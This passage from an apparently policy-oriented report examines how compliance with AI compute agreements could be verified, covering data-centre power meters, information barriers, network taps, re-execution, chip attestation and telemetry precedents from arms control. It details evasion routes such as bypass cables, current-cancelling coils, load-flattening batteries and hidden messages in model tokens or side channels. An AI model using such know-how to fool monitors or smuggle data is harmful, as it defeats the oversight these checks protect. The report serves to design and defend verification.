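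These sensors can make mistakes. If each of 60 meters has a 1% chance per year of erasing its key when no one has tampered with it, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 45%. The resulting gap in the record would look just like tampering to the inspector, so the agreement should allow for some faults. A second meter on the same cable could cover the gap.

Calibration matters much more for checking total energy than for the tracker's search for training runs. The tracker uses only relative power, so readings that are all 1% too high would not affect it, but a total-energy check would be off by the full 1%. The two sides could calibrate the meter by switching on a resistor of known size behind it and comparing its reading with those of their own instruments. A 100-kilowatt resistor would add about 3% to the load on a 3 MW switchboard, which is easy to see, but only 0.1% to the load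 on a 100 MW supply cable.

Signing data is the most mature part of a trusted meter. The nuclear test ban's International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of stations, is the nearest example of signing data from remote sensors for many countries at once. Draelos's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key authentication at all the system's critical stations. In *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999), a station that measures airborne radioactivity signed its messages and a data centre verified them. The team also replaced the station's key pair remotely and retrieved the new public key. Hart and Rembold's *Evaluation of the Geotech SMART24BH 20Vpp/5Vpp data acquisition system* tested a borehole recorder that signs its data with a plug-in cryptographic card.

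The radionuclide team also sent authenticated commands to the station. A power meter should accept as few commands as possible, because a command that raised the sampling rate would make an approved meter more useful for spying. Each command should pass through the operator in readable form and take effect only with the operator's approval.

### How the meter could still fail

The simplest way to hide power use from a meter is to run a second cable around it. The meter's digital signatures remain valid and its readings are accurate for the metered cable, but they omit the power carried by the second one. Inspectors would have to trace the cables from the supply to the halls when they install the meter, and return at unpredictable times to look for new ones.

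*Replayed signals.* An operator can't replay old messages, because their times and numbers would be wrong, but can try to feed the sensor a false current. A clamp measures the net current through its opening. If the load on a cable swings by 300 amperes, a 100-turn coil through the same opening can cancel the swing by carrying only 3 amperes in the opposite direction. The cable would still power a training run, while the meter recorded and correctly signed a flat line. A sealed housing around the clamp and a length of cable on either side would keep such a coil out. Switching on the calibration resistor at random times would expose a replayed recording but not the coil, which cancels the training run's cadence and lets other changes through.

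Either the operator or the inspector could swap the meter for another unit. A copy without the private key can't produce valid signatures, but if the operator extracted the key, a copy could report anything for years. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point to the same danger for chips that report their own location, since anyone with a chip's key could fake the report. The inspector could replace an approved meter with a rigged one on the way to the site. Seals from both sides on the transport case guard against this.

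The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used responds to signals from 34 Hz to 30 million Hz. A site meter that needs only four or five readings a second has no use for that range, which contains the signals most likely to reveal details of a model. The filter that removes them should be a separate physical part in front of the analogue-to-digital converter, not a software setting. The operator can then test it by putting a fast signal on the wire and confirming that it leaves no trace in the readings. Even a slow meter working as intended would leak a little data if planted software deliberately varied the site's load. At two bits a second, leaking a 256-bit key would take about two minutes.

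A technician who opens a meter to repair it could install something, and the operator's escort could do the same while the technician looks away. Replacing a faulty meter whole is safer than repairing it on site, and the two sides could keep a few spares from the original draw in the building under joint seal. A design can also reduce the number of visits, as Sandia's did by storing several years' worth of keys. But more visits can help the inspector by making up for weak equipment. Scher and Thiergart expect most technical methods of verifying AI agreements to need years of research, and think physical inspections can often take their place.

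The two sides also need rules for removing a meter. The inspector wants to take an old meter home to check for tampering, but its memory may contain months of readings, or data that a rigged unit collected but never sent. The meter could instead stay on site while both sides open it together, photograph the seals and circuit boards, and then destroy the memory chips.

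## Limiting what the meter reports and who receives it

A meter that both sides trust can still send the inspector far more than a compute limit requires. In most of their simulations, Kimpson and colleagues take 20 readings a second. At 16 bits per reading, the meter produces

20 × 16 × 86,400 ≈ 27.6 million bits a day

or about 3.5 megabytes. A pass-or-fail result needs one bit. Between these extremes, the meter could report the day's total energy, which fits in 32 bits, or the tracker's score for each of the day's 288 five-minute windows, which takes 576 bytes.

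### What each output reveals

| Output | Size per day | What it tells the inspector | What else it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 3.5 megabytes | What kind of work ran and roughly how much | Iteration time, faults, start and end of runs, hints of model size |
| Daily energy total | 32 bits | Roughly how much work ran | Days on which large runs start and end |
| Detection scores | 576 bytes | What kind of work ran | Times of permitted training and bulk inference |
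| Pass or fail | 1 bit | Whether the site passed one agreed test | Almost nothing while the site passes |

None of these outputs helps to find undeclared sites.

An inspector needs the raw trace to try a new analysis method on an old recording. A rival who obtains the trace can do the same, so the operator has to worry about attacks that nobody has invented yet.

A daily energy total hides the cadence of a large run but shows when the run starts and stops, as a utility's billing records already do. An operator with a grid connection therefore gives up little secrecy by reporting the total, but the inspector gets only a loose limit on hidden work.

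If the agreement bans all training at a site, an honest operator's scores are mostly noise. If it permits some training, the scores can show when each permitted run is active, and a sudden drop may point to a fault. The scores don't show the iteration time unless the device also reports the path the tracker followed.

Reporting a single bit protects the operator only if the question stays the same. Suppose an inspector can choose a new figure each day and ask whether the site's consumption exceeded it. If the load is steady, ten answers narrow the daily total to about a thousandth of the possible range. The two sides should therefore fix the threshold in advance.

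### Information barriers for plutonium

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and releases only an agreed result. *Information barriers and authentication* gives two criteria for such a device. The secret data must not reach the inspector, and the inspector must have good reason to believe the displayed result matches the real measurement. Two nuclear projects came much closer to meeting the first criterion than the second.

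From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, which was meant to let the agency confirm that plutonium had left the two countries' weapons programmes without learning its secret shape or composition. Shea recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the working group first looked for an instrument that could not pick up secrets, and found none. It settled for sensitive gamma-ray and neutron detectors behind a barrier that reported only whether the container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as in weapons material, and whether the mass exceeded an agreed threshold.

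*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design. The computers hold measurements only in memory that clears when the power goes off, and they run programs from chips that nobody can rewrite. The system takes input only from simple switches and gives output only through yes-or-no indicators. If anyone breaks into the cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

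The system also has an open mode for samples that aren't secret, in which the inspector can see all the data. The measuring instruments receive no signal showing which mode is on, so their behaviour in open mode is good evidence of how they behave in secure mode.

US specialists demonstrated prototypes in 1999 and 2000. According to Smith's *AVNG*, a Russian nuclear institute later built the full system, also called AVNG, with American money. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes three days of tests in the Russian city of Sarov in June 2009. The American observers had to stay in a conference room outside the secure area, so they followed the tests by telephone and watched a video of them each afternoon. Each morning they handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and then looked for them in the video to make sure it wasn't an old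 recording.

The samples contained between 1 and 3.5 kilograms of plutonium, and a decoy gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lights were correct every time. The system also shut down as intended when the testers opened a door or cut the power.

It is less clear whether the project had solved its technical problems. Shea quotes the working group's final report, which found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out such inspections. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) lists equipment authentication, cost and the conditions for ending monitoring as unresolved when the project stopped. Both accounts can be right, because the parties could know how to measure plutonium behind a barrier without having agreed on whose barrier to use. If the IAEA supplied the equipment, the host country would examine it by undisclosed methods, and might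 reject it without giving a reason or returning it. The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but political support ran out before they had finished. The IAEA would still have to authenticate the Russian-built system before using it.

Britain and Norway began a simpler project in 2007. Their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, describes a portable, battery-powered box made from standard electronic parts, which checks only whether plutonium has a weapons-grade mix of isotopes. The team tested it on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy, and tested it again on internationally recognised samples in 2014. They wrote the software in both a high-level language and assembly code to find out which version was easier to check.

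The two governments call the box a research tool. They had not worked out how to interpret its result for an unknown object outside the laboratory, or how both sides could stay confident in the equipment. In a 2010 exercise at a British weapons site, Norwegian inspectors knew too little about the building to judge whether the host could fool a detector there. *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) later applied the method to used reactor fuel.

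### A barrier for power readings

An information barrier at a data centre would contain the tracker and its threshold, and show only whether the site passed. This is easier than measuring plutonium in two respects. The meter's filter keeps many of the secrets out of the device, and the two sides can test the device by training a public model with all the data visible. Langner and colleagues had no equivalent test, because the unclassified samples they could show an inspector might differ greatly from the real stock.

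Verifying a compute limit is harder in another respect, because the inspector must confirm that something is absent rather than present. A host who spoils the plutonium barrier's measurement gets a red light, but if a battery flattens a data centre's load or a coil cancels the signal, the tracker detects no training and the site passes.

The device therefore needs a third result, "unable to tell", for days when the load is high but varies less than it would under any normal service. Smoothing equipment could make this result common. An agreement that counted it as a pass would let any operator with a large enough battery hide a run, while counting it as a failure would fail many honest operators. Placing the meter between the energy storage and the chips would avoid much of this problem.

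### Alarms that nobody can examine

A red light does not indicate what triggered it. In simulation, the tracker raised three false alarms in 2,000 days. At that rate, 50 compliant sites that restarted the day-long test every day would produce about 27 false alarms a year. If another site broke the agreement and set off one alarm that year, 27 of the 28 alarms would be false.

Restarting the test less often reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Each ordinary window shrinks the test's running product by about 18% on average. After a year of honest operation without a restart, the product would be so small that the test would need about 20 days to raise an alarm, even with the strongest possible evidence in every window.

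If the meter reports only one bit, an honest operator whose bulk inference keeps setting off the alarm can't use that report to prove its innocence, and a cheating operator can also blame bulk inference.

Limiting what the meter reports also makes equipment faults harder to diagnose. Both prototypes that Langner and colleagues describe failed intermittently in secure mode but not in open mode, and without diagnostic data the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. The team suggested error codes that only the host could read, sent over a one-way connection so that the host couldn't tamper with the measurement. In a data centre, the meter would also have to sign the codes, or the inspector would have only the operator's word that a fault had occurred.

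Staged release is a way to investigate alarms without giving the inspector the full trace every day. The meter signs a daily fingerprint of its readings, a short number that changes if anyone alters any of them. The inspector receives the fingerprint along with the result, while the operator stores the readings. After an alarm, the operator releases more information in steps, stopping as soon as the inspector is satisfied:

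1. The operator states what was running and when, then releases the day's scores so that the inspector can compare the times.
2. The operator releases the tracker's path for the suspicious windows. The path shows the frequency of the cycle, which the inspector can check against the site's list of known equipment frequencies.
3. Inspectors analyse the raw readings from a few windows, about 12 kilobytes each, without taking them off the site. They could use a small computing cluster that both sides can physically secure, of the kind Baker and colleagues propose.
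4. Inspectors visit the site and check the operator's explanation against the equipment and job records.

Nobody has tried this procedure at a data centre, and both sides could abuse it. An inspector who wants raw traces benefits from false alarms, so the agreement would need to limit how many times a year traces can be released. An operator with something to hide might claim to have lost the readings. The fingerprint proves that the readings existed, so the agreement could treat a missing record as a failed inspection.

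### Proving a total without showing the readings

Household electricity meters raise a similar problem. Frequent readings can show when people are at home, when they eat and when they pray, and privacy concerns had stalled the compulsory introduction of smart meters in the Netherlands. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2010) proposes a system in which the customer calculates the bill and proves it is correct without showing the electricity company any readings.

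The system relies on commitments. A commitment is a number that hides a reading but prevents anyone from later claiming that the reading was different. For a reading *a* and a random number *r*, the meter calculates

*c* = *g*ᵃ*h*ʳ

where *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by another fixed number. Multiplying two commitments adds the readings inside them:

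*g*ᵃ*h*ʳ × *g*ᵇ*h*ˢ = *g*ᵃ⁺ᵇ*h*ʳ⁺ˢ

A small example uses *g* = 2, *h* = 3 and remainders after division by 23. The meter records 3 and then 4 megawatt-hours, and picks the random numbers 5 and 4. Its commitments are 12 and 8. The operator receives the readings and the random numbers, but the inspector receives only the signed commitments.

The operator then reports a total of 7 megawatt-hours and a combined random number of 9. To check this, the inspector multiplies 12 by 8 and gets 96, which leaves a remainder of 4. 2⁷ × 3⁹ leaves the same remainder, so the total is correct. The inspector never learns that the separate readings were 3 and 4. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because with numbers this small an operator could easily find a false total that fits.

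The meter also numbers each reading, so a customer can't leave out the expensive ones. This works if the company knows how many readings to expect or the meter signs the final count. The company may also ask to see particular readings, and a customer who agrees can't substitute others. Staged release requires this protection against substitution.

The method carries over well to a compute limit checked through energy totals. An operator could add up the commitments from 60 switchboards and prove the site's total without showing how the load divides among its halls. Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss later extended the model to customers with several meters. Rial and Danezis also use a proof that a hidden number lies within a range, which would let an operator show that its total is below a cap without revealing the total. The two sides could change the calculation without replacing the meter, whereas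 a new program in an information barrier would require a new examination.

Proving that no training took place is much harder. The tracker calculates spectra, medians and logarithms, and the operator would have to prove that no path through the resulting grid scores above the threshold. A straightforward version compares 23 × 23 moves between each pair of neighbouring frames, or about 18,500 comparisons per window and 5.3 million a day. Rial and Danezis designed their system mainly for billing, though it can handle some more complicated functions. An ordinary processor behind an information barrier could easily do the tracker's calculation, but both sides would have to trust that processor.

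A more basic difference between billing and checking a compute limit is that an inspector has to infer operations from energy. A customer owes money for each kilowatt-hour, whatever it powered, so a correct total is enough to calculate the bill. But even an exact, fully proved total does not tighten the inspector's bound on hidden compute.

The basic system also fails if the company rigs the meter from the start. A company that chose the starting value of the meter's random number generator could work out the random numbers and open every commitment. An inspector who supplies the meter could do the same.

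In Rial and Danezis's remedy, the meter signs the plain readings and gives them only to the customer. The customer makes the commitments with fresh random numbers, then proves, without showing the signatures, that the meter signed the readings inside them. This takes more computation but suits a treaty better, because the meter's signatures never reach the inspector and so a rigged meter can't use them to carry hidden messages.

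### Who the inspectors work for

How well a promise to report only to inspectors protects an operator depends on who employs them. If a rival state does, the promise doesn't keep the readings from that state's intelligence service, so the operator can protect itself only by limiting what the meter reports. This arrangement does let the rival see the evidence directly instead of having to trust someone else's conclusion.

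If an international body inspects, the rival may receive only the conclusion. But the body employs people from many countries, and member governments will probably want to see the evidence before they act on a reported violation. The Trilateral Initiative would have shown even the IAEA's inspectors only pass-or-fail results because, as Shea explains, the nuclear powers' duty not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons logically extends to what they show the agency. An AI agreement could limit what a neutral inspector sees in the same way.

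The promise is most useful against a rival outside the treaty, which has no right to the results and would have to steal them. The inspectorate's archive would be an obvious target because it would hold records from many labs. At 20 readings a second, one meter produces about 1.3 gigabytes a year, so a year of raw traces from 50 sites would fit on a memory stick. A rival would gain little from stealing an archive that held only pass-or-fail results.

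### Spying through inspections in Iraq and Iran

In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had spied on Iraq through the United Nations commission that was disarming it. According to the Washington Post, American technicians had built relay stations for the inspectors' cameras and, without the commission's knowledge, hidden antennas in the stations to intercept Iraqi military communications. Richard Butler, who headed the commission, denied letting it be used for spying. US officials said their support was meant to help the inspectors uncover what Iraq was concealing.

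Limits on reporting would not have stopped the interception described in the Post, because the antennas collected signals unrelated to the inspection results. To prevent this kind of spying, a data-centre operator would have to examine the equipment before installation and watch the people who install it.

In June 2025, around the time Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, Iran accused the IAEA of giving Israel confidential information. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said its reports could hardly be a basis for military action, which was a political decision. His reply answered the complaint that the agency's findings had helped bring about the attack, but not the accusation that it had passed on secrets.

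The dispute continued in November 2026. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, accused Grossi of passing information to the country's enemies. Eslami made the accusation in an interview about an American threat to attack an Iranian site, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İran*, a Turkish news report. Later that month, a foreign ministry spokesman complained in Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) that agency reports had repeatedly reached Western media before their official release. These articles report Iranian officials' allegations and do not prove that inspectors gave secrets to an enemy.

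A pass-or-fail output would reduce the harm from both kinds of leak. A newspaper that obtained the result early would learn only whether the site had passed, and an inspector would have no readings to pass on. The operator would also have a copy of every message that left the meter, so the two sides could check whether a leaked detail came from the meter. But inspectors also learn things on their visits, such as the layout of the halls and the routes of the power cables, and limiting the meter's output does not stop them from disclosing these.

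Such details may matter more than the readings to a government that fears an attack. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). A government in that position might refuse to share even daily energy totals, since they would reveal its busiest data centre to an attacker.

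## Verification methods that do not depend on visible power use

A government that refuses to share even daily energy totals might still accept checks on the data its chips process. The operator could then flatten the power signature completely, and the inspector would check compliance using network traffic, repeated calculations or records signed by the chips.

### Network taps

A network tap is a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every data cable between a site and the outside world. The taps sit just inside the gateway that handles internet encryption, so the data passing through them are readable. An answer on its way to a user goes through these steps:

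1. A device called an active warden overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could hide a message, such as port numbers. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no message either.
2. The inspector's processor calculates a fingerprint of each group of packets and sends it to the inspector through a separate optical fibre. The operator stores the data.
3. Later, the inspector picks some fingerprints at random and challenges the operator to explain them.
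4. The operator looks up the matching requests and answers and sends them to a protected facility.
5. The facility runs the declared model on those requests and fingerprints the result. The inspector learns whether the two fingerprints match, but doesn't see the data.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The warden fills the headers with random numbers, and anyone who controlled those numbers could hide messages in them. Each side's device therefore commits to a number before receiving the other's, and the warden uses a combination of the two. Passive splitters, which have no software to tamper with, divide the light in the fibres and give the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives.

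Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) of data a year, because the usual format for streaming answers takes about 200 bytes per token. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site.

If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges find at least one false record with probability

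1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the site handles. A single smuggled model is much harder to find. One terabyte is less than a millionth of 1,260 petabytes, so 3,200 challenges would have about a 0.25% chance of finding it. Repeating them every day for a year would raise the chance to only about 60%. Random sampling is therefore better at catching an operator who misreports a steady share of its work than one who smuggles out one file.

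An operator could also hide data in a model's answers. Rounding differences between chips make it slightly uncertain which token the model should have produced, and each uncertain choice can carry part of a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 busy chips, it would total 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

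The fingerprints could also reveal secrets. If each one covered a single token, the inspector could fingerprint all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and look up which token each fingerprint matched. Taking one fingerprint per 100 packets removes this risk.

Taps at the site's edge don't record the computation, which is their main weakness for verifying a compute limit. They make it hard to take a secretly trained model out of the building, but the operator could still train one and keep it there. Taps between the chips would help, but Baker and colleagues expect the most complete version to require redesigned hardware. Even between servers, one tap might handle 100 gigabytes a second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program.

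The edge device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to demonstrate it, and they want security specialists to attack the device before anyone relies on it.

### Why the inspector also wants emissions suppressed

An inspector can't rely on cable taps if the operator can send data around them by radio, sound or the power supply. Unlike an inspector who reads a power meter and needs the site's signals to stay readable, one who uses taps wants to suppress every signal that bypasses them. Because changes in power draw can carry data, energy storage that flattens the load would help this inspector as well as the operator.

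MIRI's survey of side channels starts from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry data:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

*C* is the rate in bits a second, *B* the width of the frequency band in hertz, *S* the power of the signal and *N* the power of the noise. To limit a one-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits a second, the inspector must keep the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Enclosures and filters weaken the signal, and a jammer adds noise. The inspector can also install sensors that subtract the known jamming noise, so a hidden transmitter must stay faint to avoid detection.

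The survey aims to limit data leaks to a few kilobits a second rather than stop them all, and assumes that the operator will cheat only if the chance of getting caught is low. At 5 kilobits a second, sending out a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters would take over three years. The link would also be too slow for synchronous training with another site.

That reasoning is less reassuring for a large site if the limit applies separately to each group of racks. The survey's example encloses eight racks holding 576 chips. A site with 83,000 chips would have about 144 such groups, and if each leaked a different part of the model at 5 kilobits a second, the whole model could leave the site in about nine days. The inspector would need a second barrier around the building or a much lower limit for each group. Even one group's 5 kilobits a second can carry about 600 characters of text each second,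 so a secretly trained model could still send out written answers.

The survey's low estimate, under 1% of the monitored cluster's cost, covers materials but not guards or inspections. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden transmitters could destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars. All these figures are one author's estimates from a short study. The author is unsure whether even destructive inspections would favour the inspector, and expects governments to want a prototype they can try to defeat.

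### Running the declared work again

Re-execution means repeating a sample of the declared work on trusted machines and comparing the results. The protected facility in the tap design relies on this method. Comparing the results is difficult because the same model can give slightly different numbers on different chips. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* may not equal *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order of additions depends on the hardware and software.

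*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of this variation is predictable. To predict it, the inspector needs to know the type of chip, the exact model, how the operator split the model across chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together at each step. With this information, an emulator running on ordinary processors reproduced every bit of the intermediate results that were checked, for parts of a small language model on four types of NVIDIA chip. Exact matching would close the hidden channel in the answers, because the operator could no longer blame an odd token on rounding.

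It can also expose some undeclared work. If the operator slips an extra request into a batch, the order of additions often changes, which changes the last digits of the declared answers. But Cankaya found that batch size did not affect the results when the chips processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some newer software removes the effect, so an agreement might have to ban that software.

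Exact re-execution doesn't yet cover training, where some operations add numbers in an unpredictable order. *OVIG* (2026) describes bit-for-bit replay as difficult to deploy in optimised training systems. It compares gradients instead and accepts the kind of small differences that hardware produces in an honest run.

A match also doesn't prove that the operator did the work as declared. Baker and colleagues describe training code that seems to calculate an update but instead copies in parameters prepared earlier. They suggest further checks, such as whether a model remembers the data it has just trained on, but researchers have tested these only in limited experiments.

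### Attestation by the chips

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes on-chip attestation, in which the hardware signs a measurement of the software it loads at launch. A remote party, such as an inspector, can check the signature against the manufacturer's key. The same system encrypts the model and users' data, so the inspector can learn which software loaded without seeing either.

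The technology is improving quickly. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* said the central limitation was that it did not support work on several chips. By August, the Blackwell study described a system that also encrypts the links between chips, though a large training run still needs thousands of chips.

A harder problem is that, under a treaty, the inspector suspects the company or government that houses the chips. Makers have given up resistance to physical attack to keep these systems fast, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), so customers have to trust the cloud company that houses the machines. If someone found a flaw in the hardware, millions of chips might also have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million would cost $120 billion.

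Encrypting the links between the chips can also prevent taps from reading the data. The operator could give the protected facility the keys or turn the encryption off, but turning it off would make spying easier.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, whose design both sides could inspect. That processor would see everything going in or out and report only a broad claim, such as that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations. Opening the enclosure would erase its keys. Nobody has built such a device yet, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists resistance to tampering by states and protection of private data among the open problems.

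### What each method puts at risk

| Method | What it can show | What could leak if it fails | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter on the supply cable | Whether large synchronous training ran | Timing, iteration time and rough size of runs | Sensors exist, but no trusted meter |
| Network taps at the site's edge | Whether traffic matches declared work | Requests, answers and the model | Design only |
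| Re-execution | Whether declared work gives the declared results | The model, its software and the data | Works for inference on a small scale |
| On-chip attestation | Which software the chips loaded | The model and the data, if someone extracts the keys | On sale, but weak against the chips' owner |

The power meter reveals a little information whenever it reports raw readings, even if everything works as planned. Taps and re-execution should reveal almost nothing to the inspector, but they require the operator to put its model in a building that the inspector helps to secure. If that security failed, the lab could lose its most valuable secret.

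Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector supply and run the computers in that building, while the operator supervises their use and controls everything that leaves, including people and data. This arrangement protects the model only if the operator can find every hidden transmitter in the inspector's equipment.

### Why combine methods

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, off-chip sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify an agreement on its own, but the technical layers are unfinished and the human ones depend on people's willingness to talk. If two independent checks each miss a violation 30% of the time, both miss it 9% of the time. Real checks are not fully independent, because they can share weaknesses. For example, taps and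 power meters both rely on inspectors to find hidden cables.

People can also reveal how an operator defeated the equipment. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and knowledge of a secret training run of that size would be hard to confine to a few loyal staff. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will need to know about such a run.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements and found that four combine on-chip and off-chip checks, and three of those also call for rerunning declared work. One of the three is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which treats power draw, heat and network bandwidth as sources of "some clues" about what a site is doing.

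A power meter is useful mainly because its evidence doesn't come from the operator's chips. Compromised chips can sign a false report, but they still need electricity to train a model, even one that never leaves the building. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this idea to an H200, using a sensor on the chip's supply. The method compares readings with a recording of the declared work, which must contain only that work. If hidden training was already running when the two sides made the recording, the inspector would accept that training as normal.

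Power readings can also help account for the chips' time, even when smoothing has removed the cadence. Baker and colleagues suggest working out how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Suppose 1,000 chips run for 24 hours, which makes 24,000 chip-hours. Each chip can do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the inspector assumes that good software reaches 50% of that. If re-running the declared work confirms that it took 3.6 × 10²² operations, it accounts for 20,000 chip-hours at the assumed rate. The other 4,000 could be hidden work, or the operator's software might reach only 42% of the peak. Like the hidden-compute bound, this comparison of declared work with chip-hours leaves a wide margin of uncertainty, because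 utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90% for different kinds of work.

Power-meter readings can show that some chips were switched off, which reduces the number of chip-hours an operator has to explain. An operator who masks power use by running filler computation on idle chips loses that evidence and has to account for every chip-hour in some other way. Complete masking is possible in principle, but it makes an honest operator more dependent on network taps and re-execution, neither of which is ready to check a large training site.

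When the other methods leave too much doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching the chips off and regularly checking that they stay off. Their last resort is to shut down the whole site. A power meter is well suited to checking either step, because the inspector only needs to confirm that almost no power reaches the chips and that no unmetered cable or generator supplies them. This doesn't require identifying a workload or counting operations.

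## How arms control treaties have ruled on concealment

Arms control negotiators have dealt several times with signals that one country wanted to hide and another needed to read. The closest case to a data centre's power signature is telemetry, the measurements that a missile sends back by radio during a flight test. Engineers need these measurements because they usually can't recover the missile. During the Cold War, each superpower recorded the other's broadcasts, partly to check that the missiles complied with agreed limits and partly to learn how good they were.

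### What missile telemetry showed

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in 1979. Some of its limits were very hard to check from satellite photographs. The treaty's text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, allowed each country one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing ones by more than 5% in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the re-entry vehicles that carry the warheads, the mechanism that releases them and any decoys.

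An analyst can estimate throw-weight from the missile's acceleration, because an on-board sensor records the engine's thrust divided by the missile's mass:

mass = thrust / acceleration

Suppose the last stage produces 200,000 newtons of thrust, and the sensor reads 50 metres per second squared just before the engine stops. The mass at that moment is 4,000 kg. If the empty stage weighs 1,000 kg, the throw-weight is 3,000 kg. An error of 0.1 metres per second squared in the acceleration would change the result by 8 kg, well within the treaty's 5% margin of 150 kg. The analyst must get the thrust and the weight of the empty stage from other channels in the broadcast or from separate observations.

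Telemetry also helped to show how many re-entry vehicles a missile could release. SALT II capped the number for each missile type (ten for the Soviet RS-20) and counted every release manoeuvre in a test, even if the missile released nothing.

The same broadcasts could reveal a missile's reliability and other qualities that no treaty limited, so a country that complied fully still had a reason to encrypt them. The Soviet Union encrypted part of its telemetry. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner on the body that handled disputes under these agreements, described secrecy as a national asset to the Soviets. He said they expected something in return for giving up any significant part of it.

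### Encryption under SALT II

SALT II let each country encrypt its telemetry unless doing so impeded verification of the treaty. It did not list the channels that had to stay readable.

Graybeal thought this vagueness was wise. A precise definition might have helped the Soviets design around it, and a list of channels would have shown them what American listening posts could pick up. He also believed that Soviet uncertainty about US monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating.

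The vague wording became a problem once a dispute began. To prove that encryption impeded verification, the United States would have had to explain which data it lacked and why it needed them, which the wording was meant to keep secret. Graybeal expected such discussions to be among the most sensitive under the treaty and warned of a "slippery slope". An officer interviewed for the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* called the arrangement a "Catch 22". He recalled that the Soviets promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions but refused to add what the Americans wanted to those provisions.

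SALT II never entered into force, though both governments said they would observe its limits. From 1984, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking the encryption rule, which the Soviet Union denied. A list of alleged violations in the CIA's archive also describes encryption as a breach or circumvention of the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons, although that agreement does not mention telemetry. The two governments had no agreed list of channels, so neither could prove its case without revealing more than it wanted to.

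### START I's ban and its exceptions

START I, signed in 1991, replaced this test with a ban on most encryption. Its *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, allowed each country to encrypt telemetry only from former or retired missile types and from up to two flight tests a year of one existing type. Even then, the country could encrypt only data about the front section, and only after that section had separated from the rest of the missile. Data about the rocket stages and the release mechanism always had to stay readable.

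The protocol also restricted encapsulation, which means recording data on board instead of broadcasting them. With an exception for one American missile, a country could encapsulate only a re-entry vehicle's measurements from the period when it was surrounded by hot, electrically charged gas.

The country that ran the test also had to hand over its own records within 65 days:

- tapes of all the telemetry the missile broadcast, and of any encapsulated data it recovered
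- a description of the data format
- the missile's acceleration at least five times a second, where possible to better than 0.1 metres per second squared.

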